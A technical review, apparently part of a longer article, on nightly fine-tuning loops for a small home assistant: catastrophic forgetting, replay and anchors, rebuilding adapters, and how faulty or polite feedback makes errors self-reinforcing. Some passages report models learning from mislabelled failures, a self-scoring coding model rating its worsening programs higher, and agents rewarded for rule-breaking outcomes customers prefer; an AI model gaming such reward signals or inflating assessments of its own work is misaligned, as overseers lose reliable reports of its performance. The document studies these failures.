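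Replay adds an old lesson in which "I'm cold" should score 2. Training can then find weights that satisfy both lessons, such as −1/3, −5/3 and 7/3, because the student has three weights and the lessons set only two conditions. If w₁ were its only weight, both requests would always get the same score, and replay couldn't help.

Freezing the base model doesn't prevent forgetting, because a LoRA adapter changes what the model computes for every input. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as writing headlines. Although the adapters had less than 0.5% as many weights as the models, the average score on six general tests fell by 9.3 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights and by 20.9 points for one with 14 billion. After training, the larger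 model scored slightly lower than the smaller one had before training.

### Training on the student's own output

Training a student on its own successful actions may make it worse, even though it already takes those actions. Thinking Machines tested an extreme case by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on answers it had just written. This should change nothing on average, but the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update.

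The model probably drifts because every finite batch differs slightly from the distribution it came from. Training moves the model towards the batch, so it no longer quite matches the model that wrote the remaining examples. As these differences accumulate, the model gradually ends up training on what is in effect another model's output.

In a nightly loop, the retrained student also generates the next batch of training examples. Suppose the user is equally happy with dimmed lights or a reading lamp, and the student chooses dimmed lights 60% of the time. Over ten cosy evenings, there is a 38% chance that it will choose them at least seven times. If it chooses them exactly seven times and training reproduces that proportion, the next student will choose them 70% of the time, and its next ten training examples will come from that new distribution.

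Let p be the probability of choosing the lights and n the number of lessons in each round. The product p(1 − p) measures how mixed the student's choices are. If training matches each batch exactly, the average of this product shrinks in every round by the factor

1 − 1/n

With n = 10, only 4% of it remains after 30 rounds. The student will almost always make the same choice, although the user accepted both and every label was correct. If each round moves the student only a fraction η of the way towards the batch, the factor becomes

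1 − η²/n

With η = 0.1, 97% remains after 30 rounds. Smaller updates therefore reduce this kind of drift considerably, but they make the student slower to learn real corrections.

### A company assistant that forgot how to follow instructions

In October 2025, Thinking Machines published an experiment on restoring skills a model had lost. They wanted an assistant that knew a company's internal documents and could still follow instructions. They started with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that already followed instructions well.

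| Training | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| Company documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

For the chat examples, the original model wrote new answers to a public set of prompts. These preserved the assistant's chat skills better than answers from a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily provide better replay data. Mixing in at least 30% chat examples preserved most of the skills, but no proportion preserved all of them. A LoRA adapter learned less about the company and still lost some chat skills.

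The last step used on-policy distillation, with the original model as a second teacher. The prompts were unrelated to the company, yet the score on company questions rose from 36% to 41%. Thinking Machines suggest alternating between training on new material and using this kind of distillation to restore old behaviour.

The figures come from one model learning from documents, so they don't predict the effect of a user's corrections. In a house, an earlier model may not have learned the user's preference for "make it cosy". If it teaches the student about that request, the student may start turning the heating on again. The developer should use the earlier model for general skills, such as writing valid commands, and leave out requests where the user's preferences matter.

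### Learning from a demonstration while staying close to the old model

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent most of the damage that the restoration step repairs. The method, self-distillation fine-tuning, trains the model by on-policy distillation from a copy that is given a demonstration of a good answer in its prompt.

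On a test of software commands, the model solved 42% of tasks without a demonstration and all of them with one in its prompt. With the demonstration, its probabilities also stayed closer to the original model's (a KL divergence of 0.68) than those of a model fine-tuned to copy demonstrations (1.26). The model therefore needs to change less to learn the same skill from the teacher than from copying demonstrations.

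Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, then software commands, then medical questions. Under ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved to the next, but a model trained with self-distillation kept its earlier skills while learning new ones. Applying the Thinking Machines method to the ordinarily fine-tuned models restored only part of the lost ability.

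A model that reasons at length also improved on medical questions, from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced its score to 23.5%. Kaur and colleagues' reasoning models got worse when the teacher saw full solutions, but the medical demonstrations contained no written reasoning, which may explain why this model improved.

The main obstacle for a home assistant is the student's small size. At 3 billion weights, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning because the model couldn't learn enough from a demonstration in its prompt. It did four points better than fine-tuning at 7 billion weights and seven points better at 14 billion. A larger teacher could supply the probabilities instead, but Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test that. Their method also took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and didn't eliminate forgetting. They used expert demonstrations and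 left noisy demonstrations and user conversations to future work.

### Replay, anchors and model size

An anchor keeps the student close to an earlier model by adding the KL penalty from reinforcement learning to the copying loss:

−log π(a | s) + β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Riemer and colleagues tested it alone and with replay, which added one piece of public web text for each new example. The table gives averages over four model sizes. The two columns use different tests, so their points aren't comparable.

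| Training | General ability lost | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Anchor, β = 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Anchor, β = 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Anchor, β = 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Replay and anchor, β = 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Replay and anchor, β = 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Replay cut forgetting by about two-thirds with almost no loss of learning. A strong anchor stopped the forgetting but also prevented most of the learning. In a house, an anchor on the new lessons would have the further drawback of pulling "make it cosy" back towards the general meaning it has in the base model.

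Marek and colleagues avoid this by applying the penalty only to replayed text. They also show that replay doesn't require the original training data. A language model given only its start-of-text marker writes text that resembles its training data, and a frozen copy of the model can supply the probabilities to preserve. When they trained a 1-billion-weight model to write code for hardware design, this method almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge tests.

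Training the same model to predict web text from another source made its forgetting worse, but public web text had helped Riemer and colleagues, who couldn't get enough variety from self-generated text. Web text and self-generated text can evidently both fail, but both studies favour preserving the earlier model's probabilities over relying on sampled words alone. A sampled word is a noisier target because it is only one of the many words the model might have chosen.

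Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it again only doubled the number of training steps. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and finish much sooner without the forgetting it normally causes.

Branwen argues in *Guardian Angels* that a little replay and larger models have largely solved catastrophic forgetting, because a large model has room to store new material without overwriting the old. The evidence for replay is strong, but the evidence on size is mixed. Riemer and colleagues' larger models forgot more, both with no remedy and with replay alone, though they note that other studies found larger models forgot less when trained on large datasets. With replay and the β = 0.01 anchor together, forgetting was close to zero at every size.

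Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less, and that a very small model can run out of capacity. They trained a 6-million-weight model on 17,000 tokens per weight, then taught it Spanish. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on just 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without that loss. Many small models meant for everyday use have been trained for a very long time, so they may have little capacity left.

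However, a household's preferences take up far less room than a language. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which gives a 600-million-weight student a capacity of at least 1.2 billion bits. If each of a year's 14,600 commands contained 100 bits of new information, a generous assumption, together they would fill about 0.1% of that capacity. For this student, leaving old skills out of the training loss is probably a bigger risk than running out of room.

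### Updating the adapter or starting again

The nightly loop usually continues training yesterday's adapter, so any damage carries forward. If it instead trains a new adapter from the base model on the whole log, damage from earlier updates can't accumulate, and deleting a mistaken lesson from the log removes its effect from the next version.

*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that repeated updates can leave a model worse at imitating a person than it was without any personal training. Kim and Kim divided real researchers' publication histories into five periods and trained a 4-billion-weight model to write abstracts like each person's. Repeatedly training one adapter on the growing history lowered the word-overlap score from 0.319 after the first update to 0.282 after the fourth. In that last period, the model without personal training scored 0.298. A method that replayed selected old examples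 stayed at about 0.337.

Training on less data also helped. Using only the 30% of examples that the adapter had learned least well raised the average score from 0.300 to 0.324. A random 30% raised it to 0.312, so about half of the gain came from using less data. On product reviews, all these differences were tiny.

Retraining from scratch doesn't guarantee a better model either. Xie and colleagues trained a new adapter on the whole history at every update. The resulting model scored 0.326 on product reviews, compared with 0.279 for the model without a personal adapter, but its 0.392 on abstracts was slightly below that model's 0.399.

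*RAIE* (2026), which concerns recommendation systems, argues that fully retraining a large language model takes too much computation and can disrupt stable preferences. The computation is less of a problem for one small adapter. At the phone speed given earlier, three passes over a year's 14,600 lessons would take about 61 hours, but most of those lessons repeat plain commands. Three passes over 500 distinct lessons would take about two hours, or longer if the phone overheats. A household could therefore make small updates every night and rebuild the adapter once a month. The risk to stable preferences is more serious if the log no longer contains the lessons that taught them, so the rebuild should include old requests, even rare ones.

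### Following new wishes without losing old ones

A complete log includes wishes the user has since abandoned. Xie and colleagues showed this problem with a test in which the model had to predict whether the user would like a new film. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Preference confirmed | Preference reversed | Preference not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New adapter trained on the whole log | 78.3% | 51.4% | 64.7% |
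| WASP without an update | 99.3% | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| WASP with an update | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

For each reversed preference, the log contained two old ratings and two new ratings that contradicted them. Training gave them equal weight, so the new adapter could do no better than chance. WASP uses a separate network that reads the new ratings, updates a compact record of the user and writes the adapter's weights directly. The network was trained on 96,000 artificial histories built in the same way as the test, so WASP's near-perfect score may not carry over to real users.

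Someone training an ordinary adapter can give recent lessons more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) multiplies the loss for a preference recorded at time t by

γ^(T − 1 − t)

where T is the current time and γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.9, the newest lesson has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81.

Suppose the log has 20 lessons in which "cosy" means only the lights, and then the user starts wanting the heating as well. After k new lessons, their share of the total weight is

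(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ^(20 + k))

With enough training, this is also the student's probability of turning up the heating.

| New lessons | γ = 1 (equal weights) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 51% |
| 4 | 17% | 37% | 76% |
| 6 | 23% | 50% | 88% |
| 10 | 33% | 68% | 97% |

With equal weights, the student needs 20 new lessons to reach 50%. With γ = 0.7 it needs only two, but a single unusual evening gets 30% of the weight. A value around 0.9 is a reasonable compromise for a request as ambiguous as "cosy", but a clear instruction such as "from now on, always turn up the heating" should replace the old lessons at once.

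A lesson's weight should fall with each later lesson about the same request, rather than as time passes. If it fell by 10% every week, last December's lesson about the Christmas lights would have about 0.5% of its original weight after 50 weeks, even though the user never changed that preference.

The user's wishes may not have changed. If the 20 old lessons came from warm evenings and the new ones from cold evenings, both sets are still right. The developer should add the room temperature to the student's input and keep both sets, because reducing the weight of the old lessons would make the student wrong again in spring.

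### Moving to a new base model

Upgrading the base model can make the user's adapter unusable. Between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B, for example, the number of layers fell from 28 to 24 and the vocabulary grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, so the old adapter doesn't fit the new model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) also tested an update that kept the same structure. The old adapter loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 23% of previously correct answers became wrong.

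If the log still contains the user's choices and corrections, the household can train a new adapter on them. Heirloom is for cases where these labels are gone but the old personal model still exists:

1. The old model reads stored inputs, such as film descriptions without the user's tags, and records its probability for each possible tag.
2. The phone unloads the old base model and loads the new one, since both may not fit in memory.
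3. A new adapter trains to match the recorded probabilities. It starts from a general adapter that the phone's maker supplies for the task.

The old and new models can have different vocabularies because Heirloom compares their probabilities for whole tags. For free text, the old model writes answers and the new one learns to reproduce them. The table shows accuracy on film tags for 19 users.

| Model | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
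|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal model | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New base with the general adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Heirloom with stored inputs | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| Heirloom with public inputs | 53.8% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| Retraining on the user's labels | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

Chen and colleagues got only 43 to 44% accuracy when they used the old base model without the personal adapter as the teacher, so most of the benefit came from what the old model had learned about the user. The transfer to the 4-billion-weight Qwen model took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery, while retraining on the labels took about ten minutes.

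Keeping more of the inputs helped users with long histories. In a test of product ratings, the new model's accuracy was 0.9 points below the old model's when it used 128 of 450 stored reviews, and 0.7 points above when it used all 450. For headlines, retraining on the user's own headlines still worked better than copying the old model's. These tests used recorded histories and one upgrade at a time, so they don't show what happens over several upgrades when each new model learns from the one before it.

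Deleting the labels also doesn't delete everything they revealed, because the old model's top answer on a stored input often matches the label the user chose. This makes the old model a good teacher, but it also passes on its mistakes. Retraining on the user's labels corrected more of these mistakes than Heirloom did. If the old model still turns up the heating on some evenings when the user wants only the lights, its replacement will probably learn to do the same.

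## How errors reinforce themselves

Suppose the user is too polite to complain. On a cosy evening, the student dims the lights and turns up the heating. The user says "thanks, that's kind", but later turns the radiator down by hand, which the log doesn't record. The teacher labels the action good because of the thanks. That night's training makes the student more likely to turn up the heating, so it does this on more evenings and gets more thanks. After a few weeks, most of the lessons about "cosy" teach the wrong action.

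An error reinforces itself when the teacher accepts a wrong action and so makes the small model more likely to repeat it. The action then appears more often in the log and supplies more of the next round's training examples. Unlike the declines in the previous section, which could happen even with correct labels, this usually requires a teacher that keeps making the same kind of mistake.

A teacher that mislabels one action in ten at random does much less harm than one that makes systematic errors, because it still accepts a right action nine times as often as a wrong one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by training models to add and subtract long decimals, with rewards from a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker made random errors, the models mostly learned more slowly but got about as far. When it accepted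 any answer that was roughly right, they stopped improving too early. When the only wrong answers it accepted were near misses on one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes but the models did worse, probably because all the mistakes pushed them in the same direction. A teacher that accepts a room being slightly too warm but never too cold could have the same effect on a heating schedule.

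Other experiments had mostly similar results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one of those studies, a 7-billion-weight model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But an 8-billion-weight model from another family collapsed at 30%, so random errors aren't always harmless.

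### The odds of success from one round to the next

A simple model shows when an error grows and when it dies out. For one kind of request, let p be the share of the student's actions that succeed. As before, the teacher accepts a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures. Suppose the student trains only on accepted actions and then reproduces their mix exactly. Its new success rate is the lesson precision from the section on judging:

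p′ = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

The new failure rate has the same denominator, with b(1 − p) on top. Dividing one by the other gives

p′ / (1 − p′) = (a/b) × p / (1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of success by a/b. The table starts from a success rate of 60%, which is odds of 1.5.

| Teacher | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.3 | 60% | 82% | 93% | 98% | more than 99% |
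| a = 0.3, b = 0.6 | 60% | 43% | 27% | 16% | 4% |

The teacher in the upper row accepts almost a third of all failures, but the student still improves. The lower row could describe the polite user, who thanks the assistant for its effort when it gets "cosy" wrong and often says nothing when it gets it right.

Both rows can apply in the same house. Suppose 38 of the day's 40 commands are ordinary ones that the student gets right 85% of the time and the teacher judges with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The other two are like "cosy" and have the numbers from the lower row. At the start, 87% of the teacher's verdicts are correct. In this model, after five rounds the student's overall success rate rises from 84% to 95%, while its success on the two cosy requests falls from 60% to 4%. A developer who looked only at the averages would see steady improvement. Estimating a and b separately for each kind of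 request is therefore more useful than measuring the teacher's overall accuracy.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same turning point for reinforcement learning with GRPO. In their analysis, wrong answers take over if b is greater than a. If a is greater than b, wrong answers die out, and noise mainly affects how fast this happens. The researchers trained a 3-billion-weight model to write Python programs, with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as the analysis predicted.

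Checkers that developers use in practice may do less harm than the worst cases suggest. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined software tests that were too lenient but right on average, and found that training on them didn't amplify the wrong programs they let through. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on certain tasks.

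The simple model leaves out several effects. Real training moves the student only part of the way towards the new mix, and replaying old lessons slows it further. Training also changes how the student handles related requests, so a wrong lesson about "cosy" can affect "make it nice in here". Corrected actions can break the cycle, because they put the right action into the lessons even when the student failed. The values of a and b do not stay fixed either. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, whose mistakes were presumably harder to spot. The simple model also describes averages, but a household's log may yield only a handful of lessons a night, in which case chance matters a great deal, as the long simulations below show.

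### Actions the student never tries

An action with a probability of zero stays at zero however much its odds are multiplied. If the student never turns on just the reading lamp, the log contains no feedback on that action, even if the user would like it best. A language model rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. With two cosy evenings a week, an action with a probability of 0.001 would come up about once in ten years.

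An action can also disappear by accident. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a die ten times without getting a 2, then reweighting the die to match those rolls. The reweighted die will never land on 2. The chance of missing any particular number in ten rolls is 16%. If the student uses the reading lamp on one cosy evening in ten, there is a 35% chance that it won't use it on any of the next ten such evenings.

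*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a general version of this process, in which users pick the outputs they like and the next model trains on those picks. Over many rounds, the model converges on the best outputs that the original model could already produce, and it loses variety. If users choose from a very large number of outputs each time, t rounds have the same effect as preference training with a KL penalty of β = 1/t, so each extra round lets the model move further from the original. Mixing in data from a fixed source each round keeps the model closer to the original while still raising user satisfaction.

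Recommender systems, which choose the films or products a person sees, have a similar problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that only recommended items receive feedback. Adding this feedback to the training data strengthens the system's existing bias, and adding it to the test data hides that bias. A household test built entirely from the student's own log would have the same flaw, since it would contain almost no evenings with only the reading lamp.

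*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) adds that the feedback on an item depends on which other options the system showed with it. A home assistant shows the user only one version of a room at a time, so "Lovely" means that the user liked the dimmed lights, but doesn't show whether they liked them more than the lamp.

The user may change too. Someone who gets extra heat every cosy evening may come to like it, which would make the student right, or may just stop complaining. The log could look the same in both cases.

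*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) suggests offering more variety when the system is uncertain about what a user wants, because the user's responses improve what it learns. A home assistant could occasionally try the reading lamp, which the user can switch off in a second, but it shouldn't experiment with alarms. Exploration is slow for rare requests. If the user asks for a cosy evening twice a week and the student experiments on 10% of those requests, it will try something new about once every five weeks. A teacher-written correction is much faster when the user's reply reveals the right action.

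### A simulated year of shopping

The longest test of a nightly loop is Kongsilp's simulated shopping assistant. He ran 127 "lives", each lasting from 14 days to a year. Nearly all the shopping experiments used five lives per judge.

Each life followed the daily cycle from the first section, with 30 tasks a day. The shop had 1,000 products, and the student acted with some randomness to explore. Nightly training combined the new lessons with recent examples, up to 150 in all, so older lessons gradually dropped out. The morning test had 50 tasks and was scored from 0 to 100 on how well the student's purchases matched the requests.

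The first experiment compared five arrangements over 14 days. Its simulated user reacted plainly, saying "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase, and stayed silent 20% of the time.

| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's own scoring, which knew the true outcome | 63 |
| A fixed rule that read the user's stated verdict without error | 42 |
| The student, without the user's reaction | 27 |
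| The student, with the user's reaction | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

The students that judged themselves started well. After a week, they averaged 55 without the user's reaction and 45 with it, but by day 14 all nine of those lives scored lower than on day 7. The stated verdict produced between zero and seven lessons per life, none of them wrong, but two of the five lives hardly improved.

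Kongsilp then ran a year-long test of the self-judging student that heard the user. Its average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five lives at zero. In the one life that used true outcomes, the score rose to 64 within two weeks and never fell below 55 afterwards. Scores declined within two weeks with each of four adapter designs, including some that froze older adapters to protect what they had learned.

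Kongsilp's self-judging students accepted many failed attempts, which made up 17% to 47% of their lessons. But this share didn't separate the good self-judging lives from the bad ones very well. Under every judge except the true outcome, students also got a second try at failed tasks, and their training then included pairs of failed and successful attempts. Kongsilp didn't test true outcomes with these retries or self-judging without them, so the retries may account for part of the gap between the two.

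### A few polite thanks

The remaining shopping experiments used the separate, frozen model that reads the user's reaction. The section on judging describes its three versions. From the second version onwards, the simulated user behaved more like a person, with polite complaints, vague replies and reluctant acceptance.

| Version of the reader | Scores of the five lives on day 14 | Average with true outcomes |
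|---|---|---|
| First, with the plain user | four between 34 and 59, one at 6 | 62 |
| Second, with the realistic user | 55, 57, and three between 0 and 3 | 62 |
| Third, with the realistic user | four between 53 and 60, one at 0 | 63 |

The three bad lives with the second version collapsed after one night. In one of them, the user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the student bought nothing. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reply the top score with a confidence of 0.92. In each collapsed life, the student learned from between one and three such replies on the first night. Over all 14 days, at least 96% of the lessons in those lives were failures.

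On average, the second version accepted successes at a higher rate than failures, so by the odds formula the student should have improved. The collapse probably came from having so few lessons. Suppose a student succeeds at 15% of its 30 daily tasks, and the reader accepts 40% of successes and 5% of failures. By the formula, the odds of success should rise eightfold. But the reader accepts fewer than two successes on an average first day, and there is about a 12% chance that it accepts at least one failure and no successes. After such a day, a student that copied its lessons exactly would never succeed again, because the reader would have no successes to accept the next day.

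Kongsilp's first-night results fit this explanation. Of the 20 lives that used any version of the reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with a score between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or higher, and one never received a lesson and stayed at 6.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation over whole lives, because low scores also cause bad lessons. A student that has already collapsed can only produce failures. Across 97 lives, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 would mean that more failures always went with a lower score. Without the lives that used true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61.

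The skill in these experiments was also unusually simple. Before training, the student bought something in only 19% of test tasks and usually ran out of its 15 steps. When trained on true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of tasks by day 14, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. It had mostly learned to press the "Buy Now" button, which collapsed students had mostly stopped doing. A few wrong lessons might do less damage to a skill made of many separate habits, such as running a house.

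### When the customer can't check

In another experiment, Kongsilp moved the student to τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings, orders and phone plans in a database. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customers and could see the conversation but not the database. The student practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days, and Kongsilp also tested it on telecom tasks it had never practised.

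The third version of the reader chose lessons based on how each conversation ended. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, and the student failed to do it. The customer, wrongly believing the request had been carried out, said that this was all they needed and thanked the agent. The reader correctly classified the customer as satisfied and approved the conversation with a confidence of 0.99.

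In 80% of the accepted conversations across all these lives, the agent had failed the task but the customer had thanked it. The table shows the share of tasks that the larger student (1.7 billion weights) completed on the first and last days.

| Lessons chosen by | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |
| True outcomes | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |

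The difference on airline tasks is clear, but each row averages only three lives, and changes of less than about ten points could be due to chance. The final difference over all tasks, 4% against 13%, was not statistically significant. No student did the same work without training, so the falls are measured only from the first day. The smaller student, with 0.6 billion weights, did slightly better with the reader (15% of all tasks) than with true outcomes (13%). Kongsilp attributes its avoiding a similar fall to learning so little, from only about two conversations a day.

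### Too few lessons, or too many of one kind

Filtering by true outcomes kept every failed conversation out of the training, but the student still got worse overall. Although there were more than twice as many retail tasks as airline tasks to practise on, about three-quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks because the small models succeeded at those more often.

The loop can also reinforce itself without any wrong labels, because the student gets the most practice at what it already does well. Suppose it gets 19 of 20 daily light commands right, but only one in five requests for "cosy", which come twice a day. If only its successes become lessons, an average day yields 19 about lights and 0.4 about "cosy". Kongsilp suggests balancing the replayed lessons across skills, but hasn't tested this. A household could easily limit the number of light lessons, but getting more about "cosy"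 would require corrected actions, because the student rarely succeeds at it.

Too few lessons may also cause problems. Kongsilp continued the shopping lives with the third version of the reader for 60 days. The four good lives had scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but they fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, when they did no better than the students that judged themselves. Only 2 to 10% of their lessons were failures, but they received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the lives with true outcomes. Because the reader was cautious, they learned from only 10 to 13% of their own successes.

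It isn't clear that the small number of lessons caused this. Some students in the earlier experiments learned from even fewer and kept their gains, though only for 14 days. One possibility is the random drift described in the previous section, which is stronger when each round has fewer examples. Kongsilp proposes limiting a student with true outcomes to two lessons a day, which would be a good test. Until someone runs that test, a household with few clear reactions has a good reason to skip training on some nights. With the second version of the reader, Kongsilp tried waiting for five new lessons before training, but two of five lives still collapsed, so waiting doesn't protect against bad lessons.

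### Models trained on their own output

Research on model collapse covers what happens when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. The nightly loop is similar, except that the teacher filters the output first.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested several filters on programming models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. Every version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 1.5 billion weights, ended far below its starting point on the programming tests HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and this was typical of the models tested.

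| Filter | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Accepted programs that ran, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 37.2% | 58.2% | – |
| None | 4.3% | 8.2% | 33.4% |
| The program must compile | 9.8% | 12.7% | 89.8% |
| The model scores its own programs | 12.2% | 7.1% | 32.0% |

Song and colleagues observed that the self-scoring model could give its own programs higher scores as they got worse. They also proved that a filter has no effect if it accepts everything the model writes at the same rate (a/b = 1 in the odds formula). They conclude that a stable loop needs an external check, but their results only partly support this. Self-scoring did best on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, and the external compile check, which a program can pass without solving the problem, didn't prevent the decline either.

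Some researchers dispute the more alarming predictions about model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight different definitions of the term in 28 papers, some of them contradictory. They point out that many of the worst results assume that developers delete all the old data after every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that in a simple statistical model, the error grows with every round if new data replaces the old, but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulates. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a stronger version of this result. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persisted even with real data mixed in.

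Keeping the log is sensible for the nightly loop, but it also keeps examples that were wrongly accepted. In the 60-day experiment, Kongsilp's collapsed student kept replaying bad training examples. Accumulating data is more reliable for preventing random errors from building up than for correcting a teacher's consistent bias.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied that situation with a verifier that accepts or rejects the student's output. In their statistical model, filtering helps at first because it removes random errors. Over many rounds, however, the student converges on the verifier's assumptions. If these are slightly wrong, the student improves for a while, then levels off or gets worse. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but doesn't change what the student converges on. For example, if the teacher equates a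 cosy room with a warm one, a student trained on its verdicts for long enough will do the same.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers the worse case, in which training data is selected against users' preferences, and finds that retraining is vulnerable to it. The paper studies deliberate sabotage, but a polite user can produce the same pattern by accident.

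### Would a stronger teacher avoid this?

A frontier model would probably avoid many of the errors that Kongsilp's tiny readers made, such as mistaking "thank you so much for trying" for success. Yi and colleagues also found that better verifiers gave better results. They started with an image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on whichever of its own images a verifier rated best. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator came close to one trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or even got worse.

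Using a larger model does not fully prevent these errors. Gupta and Joshi report that larger judges were not reliably harder to fool, and that nine frontier judges made such similar mistakes that their combined votes were only about as informative as two independent ones. Kongsilp's 32-billion-weight model, which labelled the readers' training data, also misread many polite complaints. That model is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, but nobody has tested one of those in a long nightly loop.

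Even a perfect reader of reactions has a limit. Let A(o) be the probability that it accepts reaction o. Then

a = Σ P(o | success) × A(o)

b = Σ P(o | failure) × A(o)

with the sums running over every possible reaction. If customers respond in the same way to successes and failures, the two probabilities are equal for every reaction, so a = b whatever rule the reader follows. Better reading can't change the odds of success because the reactions contain no information about it.

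On the airline tasks, the reader had even accepted failures more often than successes before any training (30% against 6%). Kongsilp notes that the right answer to some of these tasks was to refuse. A customer probably thanks an agent less warmly for a correct refusal than for a refund that breaks the rules, so a reader that judged customers' reactions accurately would reward the wrong behaviour.

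The nightly teacher can judge better if it has more than the user's reaction. A strong model could notice that the Saturday alarm described in the section on judging was set wrong, even though the user said thanks. It could also check an airline agent's actions against the written rules. This is the best argument for a strong teacher with a complete log, though even a strong teacher can't use information that nobody recorded.

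### Waiting for the outcome

A system can often find out later what neither the user nor the teacher model knew at the time. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, because politeness can distort what they say. He hasn't tested the idea. In a house, how long the system would have to wait for this evidence would depend on the action.

| Action | When to judge it | Useful evidence |
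|---|---|---|
| Dim the lights | After a few minutes | The user changes the brightness |
| Turn up the heating | At the end of the evening | Somebody turns the thermostat down |
| Set an alarm | When it is due | It rings at the requested time |
| Order a product | After the return period | The user sends it back |

The user's behaviour is still imperfect evidence, and it shows failure more reliably than success. Somebody may leave the heating on because they have gone to bed, or keep the wrong shoes because returning them is a nuisance.

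The odds model gives a rough idea of how many verified lessons a student needs. Suppose a share v of the lessons about one kind of request is verified and always right, while the teacher chooses the rest and accepts more failures than successes. If the student matches the mix each time, its success rate settles where

p = v + (1 − v) × ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

Apart from the case where the student never fails, the solution is

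p = v × b / (b − a)

up to a maximum of 100%. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, this is simply twice v. If 10% of the lessons are verified, the student settles at a success rate of 20%, and it needs 50% to reach full success. A few verified lessons therefore prevent complete collapse but can't make up for a badly misleading teacher.

Experiments with true checks show a similar dependence. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a correct one for some training steps. When the faulty checker had only stalled progress, using the correct one on every tenth step repaired most of the damage. When the faulty checker had made the model collapse, using the correct one on every tenth step only slowed the collapse, but using it on every second step prevented it.

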